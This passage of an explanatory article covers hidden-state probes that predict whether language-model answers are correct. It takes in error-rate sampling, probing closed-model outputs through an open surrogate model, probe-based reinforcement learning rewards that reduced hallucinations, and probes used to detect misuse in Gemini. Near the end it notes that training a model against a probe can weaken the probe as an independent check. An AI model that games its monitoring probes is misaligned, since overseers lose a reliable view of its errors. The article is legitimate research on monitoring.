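The weekly sample has to be large enough to reveal a rise in the error rate. Suppose 5% of delivered answers are normally wrong and the developer grades 400 a week, so about 20 of those graded will be wrong. If the alarm is set to go off at 30 or more errors, it will go off by chance in about 2% of normal weeks, or roughly once a year. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, the alarm has about a 96% chance of going off each week. For a rare type of query, the developer has to give it a larger share of the sample or combine several weeks of grades.

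An invented example shows why flagged answers alone aren't enough. A system handles 10,000 queries a week and flags 2,000 of the answers:

| | Normal week | Bad week |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among 2,000 flagged answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong among 8,000 delivered answers | 160 | 1,600 |
| Share of all errors flagged | 86% | 38% |

The flagged answers look the same in both weeks, and coverage is 80% in both. The tenfold increase in errors is visible only in the delivered answers. Refitting the probe on flagged answers alone would also leave out the errors it had scored as safe, which are the most important ones to train it on.

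When combining the two samples, the developer must weight each by its share of the traffic. In the normal week, combining equal-sized samples of delivered and flagged answers without weighting would give an estimated overall error rate of 26%, but the true rate is 11.6%.

### Who can read the hidden states

A model's provider, or anyone who runs a downloadable model, can follow this routine. Ordinary customers of a closed model can't, because they don't get its hidden states. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) reports that most widely used models offer at best the probabilities of a few likely tokens, and that the Claude and GPT-5 families don't offer even those.

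A customer can instead run the finished text through an open model and probe that model's hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues did this to check whether answers were supported by documents in the prompt. They gave the open model the documents, the question and the answer, and the probe used the hidden states from a middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. They trained the probe on 15,090 of the human-marked answers in RAGTruth.

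With open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89, and each check took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. Asking the same models whether the answer was supported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, though the researchers tried just one prompt. The customer must pay to host the second model. At two bytes per parameter, the largest needs 28 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone.

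These AUROCs pool answers from six models with very different error rates, which makes the task easier. On GPT-4's answers alone, the largest open model's probe reached an AUROC of 0.81. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made unsupported claims in about 10% of their answers. For these two models, the probe's F1 score at a cut-off of 0.5 was about 0.40, compared with 0.76 overall. A customer would therefore need graded answers from the closed model to set a suitable cut-off.

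This arrangement has the advantage that the customer decides when the open model changes. If the closed model's provider updates it without notice, the probe still reads the same open model, but the new answers may contain different errors. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one answering model out of the training data, the AUROC changed by no more than about 0.02 on average. All six models date from 2023, so newer models need to be tested separately.

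The method is more limited when no document contains the answer, because the open model may have learned fewer facts than the model it checks. Obeso and colleagues found that probes did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, and suggested that smaller detectors lack the knowledge to verify some true claims. If a closed model correctly names an obscure enzyme, a small open model may be unable to distinguish that name from an invented one. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), which also uses a second model, did not test claims from outside the supplied text.

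The customer also cannot assume that the two models rely on the same parts of a text, even when they give the same answer. Chlenski and colleagues compared how strongly different models favoured "yes" or "no" on reading questions. For a typical pair of one open and one closed model, one model's preferences accounted for 67% of the variation in the other's. When the researchers removed sentences from the prompt, the resulting changes in one model's preferences accounted for only 40% of the variation in the other's changes.

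### Probes as training rewards

A developer can also use a probe to train the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire did this with Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label the factual claims in Gemma's long answers, then trained one probe to locate claims and another to predict which were false.

When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, writing any new text itself. Two more probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the error. The reward for reinforcement learning was their scores multiplied by the original model's ratings of legibility and relevance. During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model. The researchers estimate that using Gemini as the grader would have cost about 90 times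 as much.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims by itself, 13 from fixing individual claims, and 35 from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose among them. Deploying the trained model without the probes would therefore reduce hallucinations by only about 10%.

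Some of the gain didn't depend on training. According to Goodfire's web summary, *Features as Rewards*, inserting corrections from the untrained model made the rest of its answers 24.9% less prone to hallucination. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by saying less. Gemini graded the final results with much the same process that had supplied the training labels, so any systematic mistakes could carry over. The researchers also checked labels by hand.

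The probes remained informative after training. On the trained model's hidden states, 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, and they caught 56% of all hallucinations. In a text with 50 false claims, they would catch 28 and wrongly flag about 5 true ones. In a comparison based on one training run, the reward probes also selected corrections about as well from the trained model's hidden states as from the original's. Training a model against a probe can still weaken the probe as an independent check. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) saw a small model's performance collapse when they added a correctness probe to its reward.

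### Use in public products

Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse rather than wrong answers. Kramár and colleagues also tested a system that uses the probe for clear cases and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of queries passed on, the system made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The same arrangement could work for predicting correctness if the second model can check the facts.

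The papers by Kramár and colleagues and by Prasad and colleagues show that a provider can run probes at scale. Neither describes a public product that withholds answers because of a correctness score, so they leave open whether any provider uses probes to decide which answers to deliver.
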